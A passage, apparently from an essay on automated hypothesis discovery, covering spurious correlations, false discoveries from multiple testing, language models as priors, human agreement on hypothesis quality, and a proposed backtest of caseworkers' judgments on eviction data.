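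The method for researcher-specified covariates can remove some coincidences, because it looks for features that predict the outcome after allowing for factors the researcher has listed. It gives no protection against a coincidence such as snow unless the researcher thinks to list it. Even then, if every labelled husky stood on snow, the data would contain little evidence for separating the effect of the snow from that of the animal.

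Testing many hypotheses also produces false discoveries. If a machine tested 1,000 false hypotheses about evictions, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 would pass. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends combining large-scale searches for hypotheses with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses.

These methods mostly leave out the person's judgment of which hypotheses are plausible. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) uses a language model for that judgment. The model reads a summary of the dataset and proposes hypotheses that seem likely given its training, and another part of the system tests them. This may find good hypotheses quickly, but the prior now comes from a neural network, which Christiano wanted to avoid.

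*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) offers some evidence that people can agree on which hypothesis is best. Three people with graduate degrees in science or related subjects answered 100 questions, each time choosing which of three hypotheses explained the observations best and most concisely. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automatic measure of quality gave its highest score to the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length and 33% for guessing.

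But these were small, artificial puzzles, and the judges could see all the observations. The judges' agreement also doesn't show that they were right, since three people might all find the same false explanation attractive. People have a harder task in Christiano's scheme, because they have to judge a hypothesis without reading the data, and their judgment has to help when conditions change.

The agency could test this with old files. A helper would search the files up to 2022 for assumptions, and caseworkers who hadn't seen the results would rate how plausible each one was. The agency could then measure how well each assumption predicted evictions in 2023 and 2024, after rents and laws had changed. If the plausible assumptions predicted evictions better than implausible ones that had fitted the earlier files equally well, the caseworkers' judgment would have added information that the earlier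 data couldn't provide. The test would cover only two later years, though, so an assumption the caseworkers favoured could still fail in the third.
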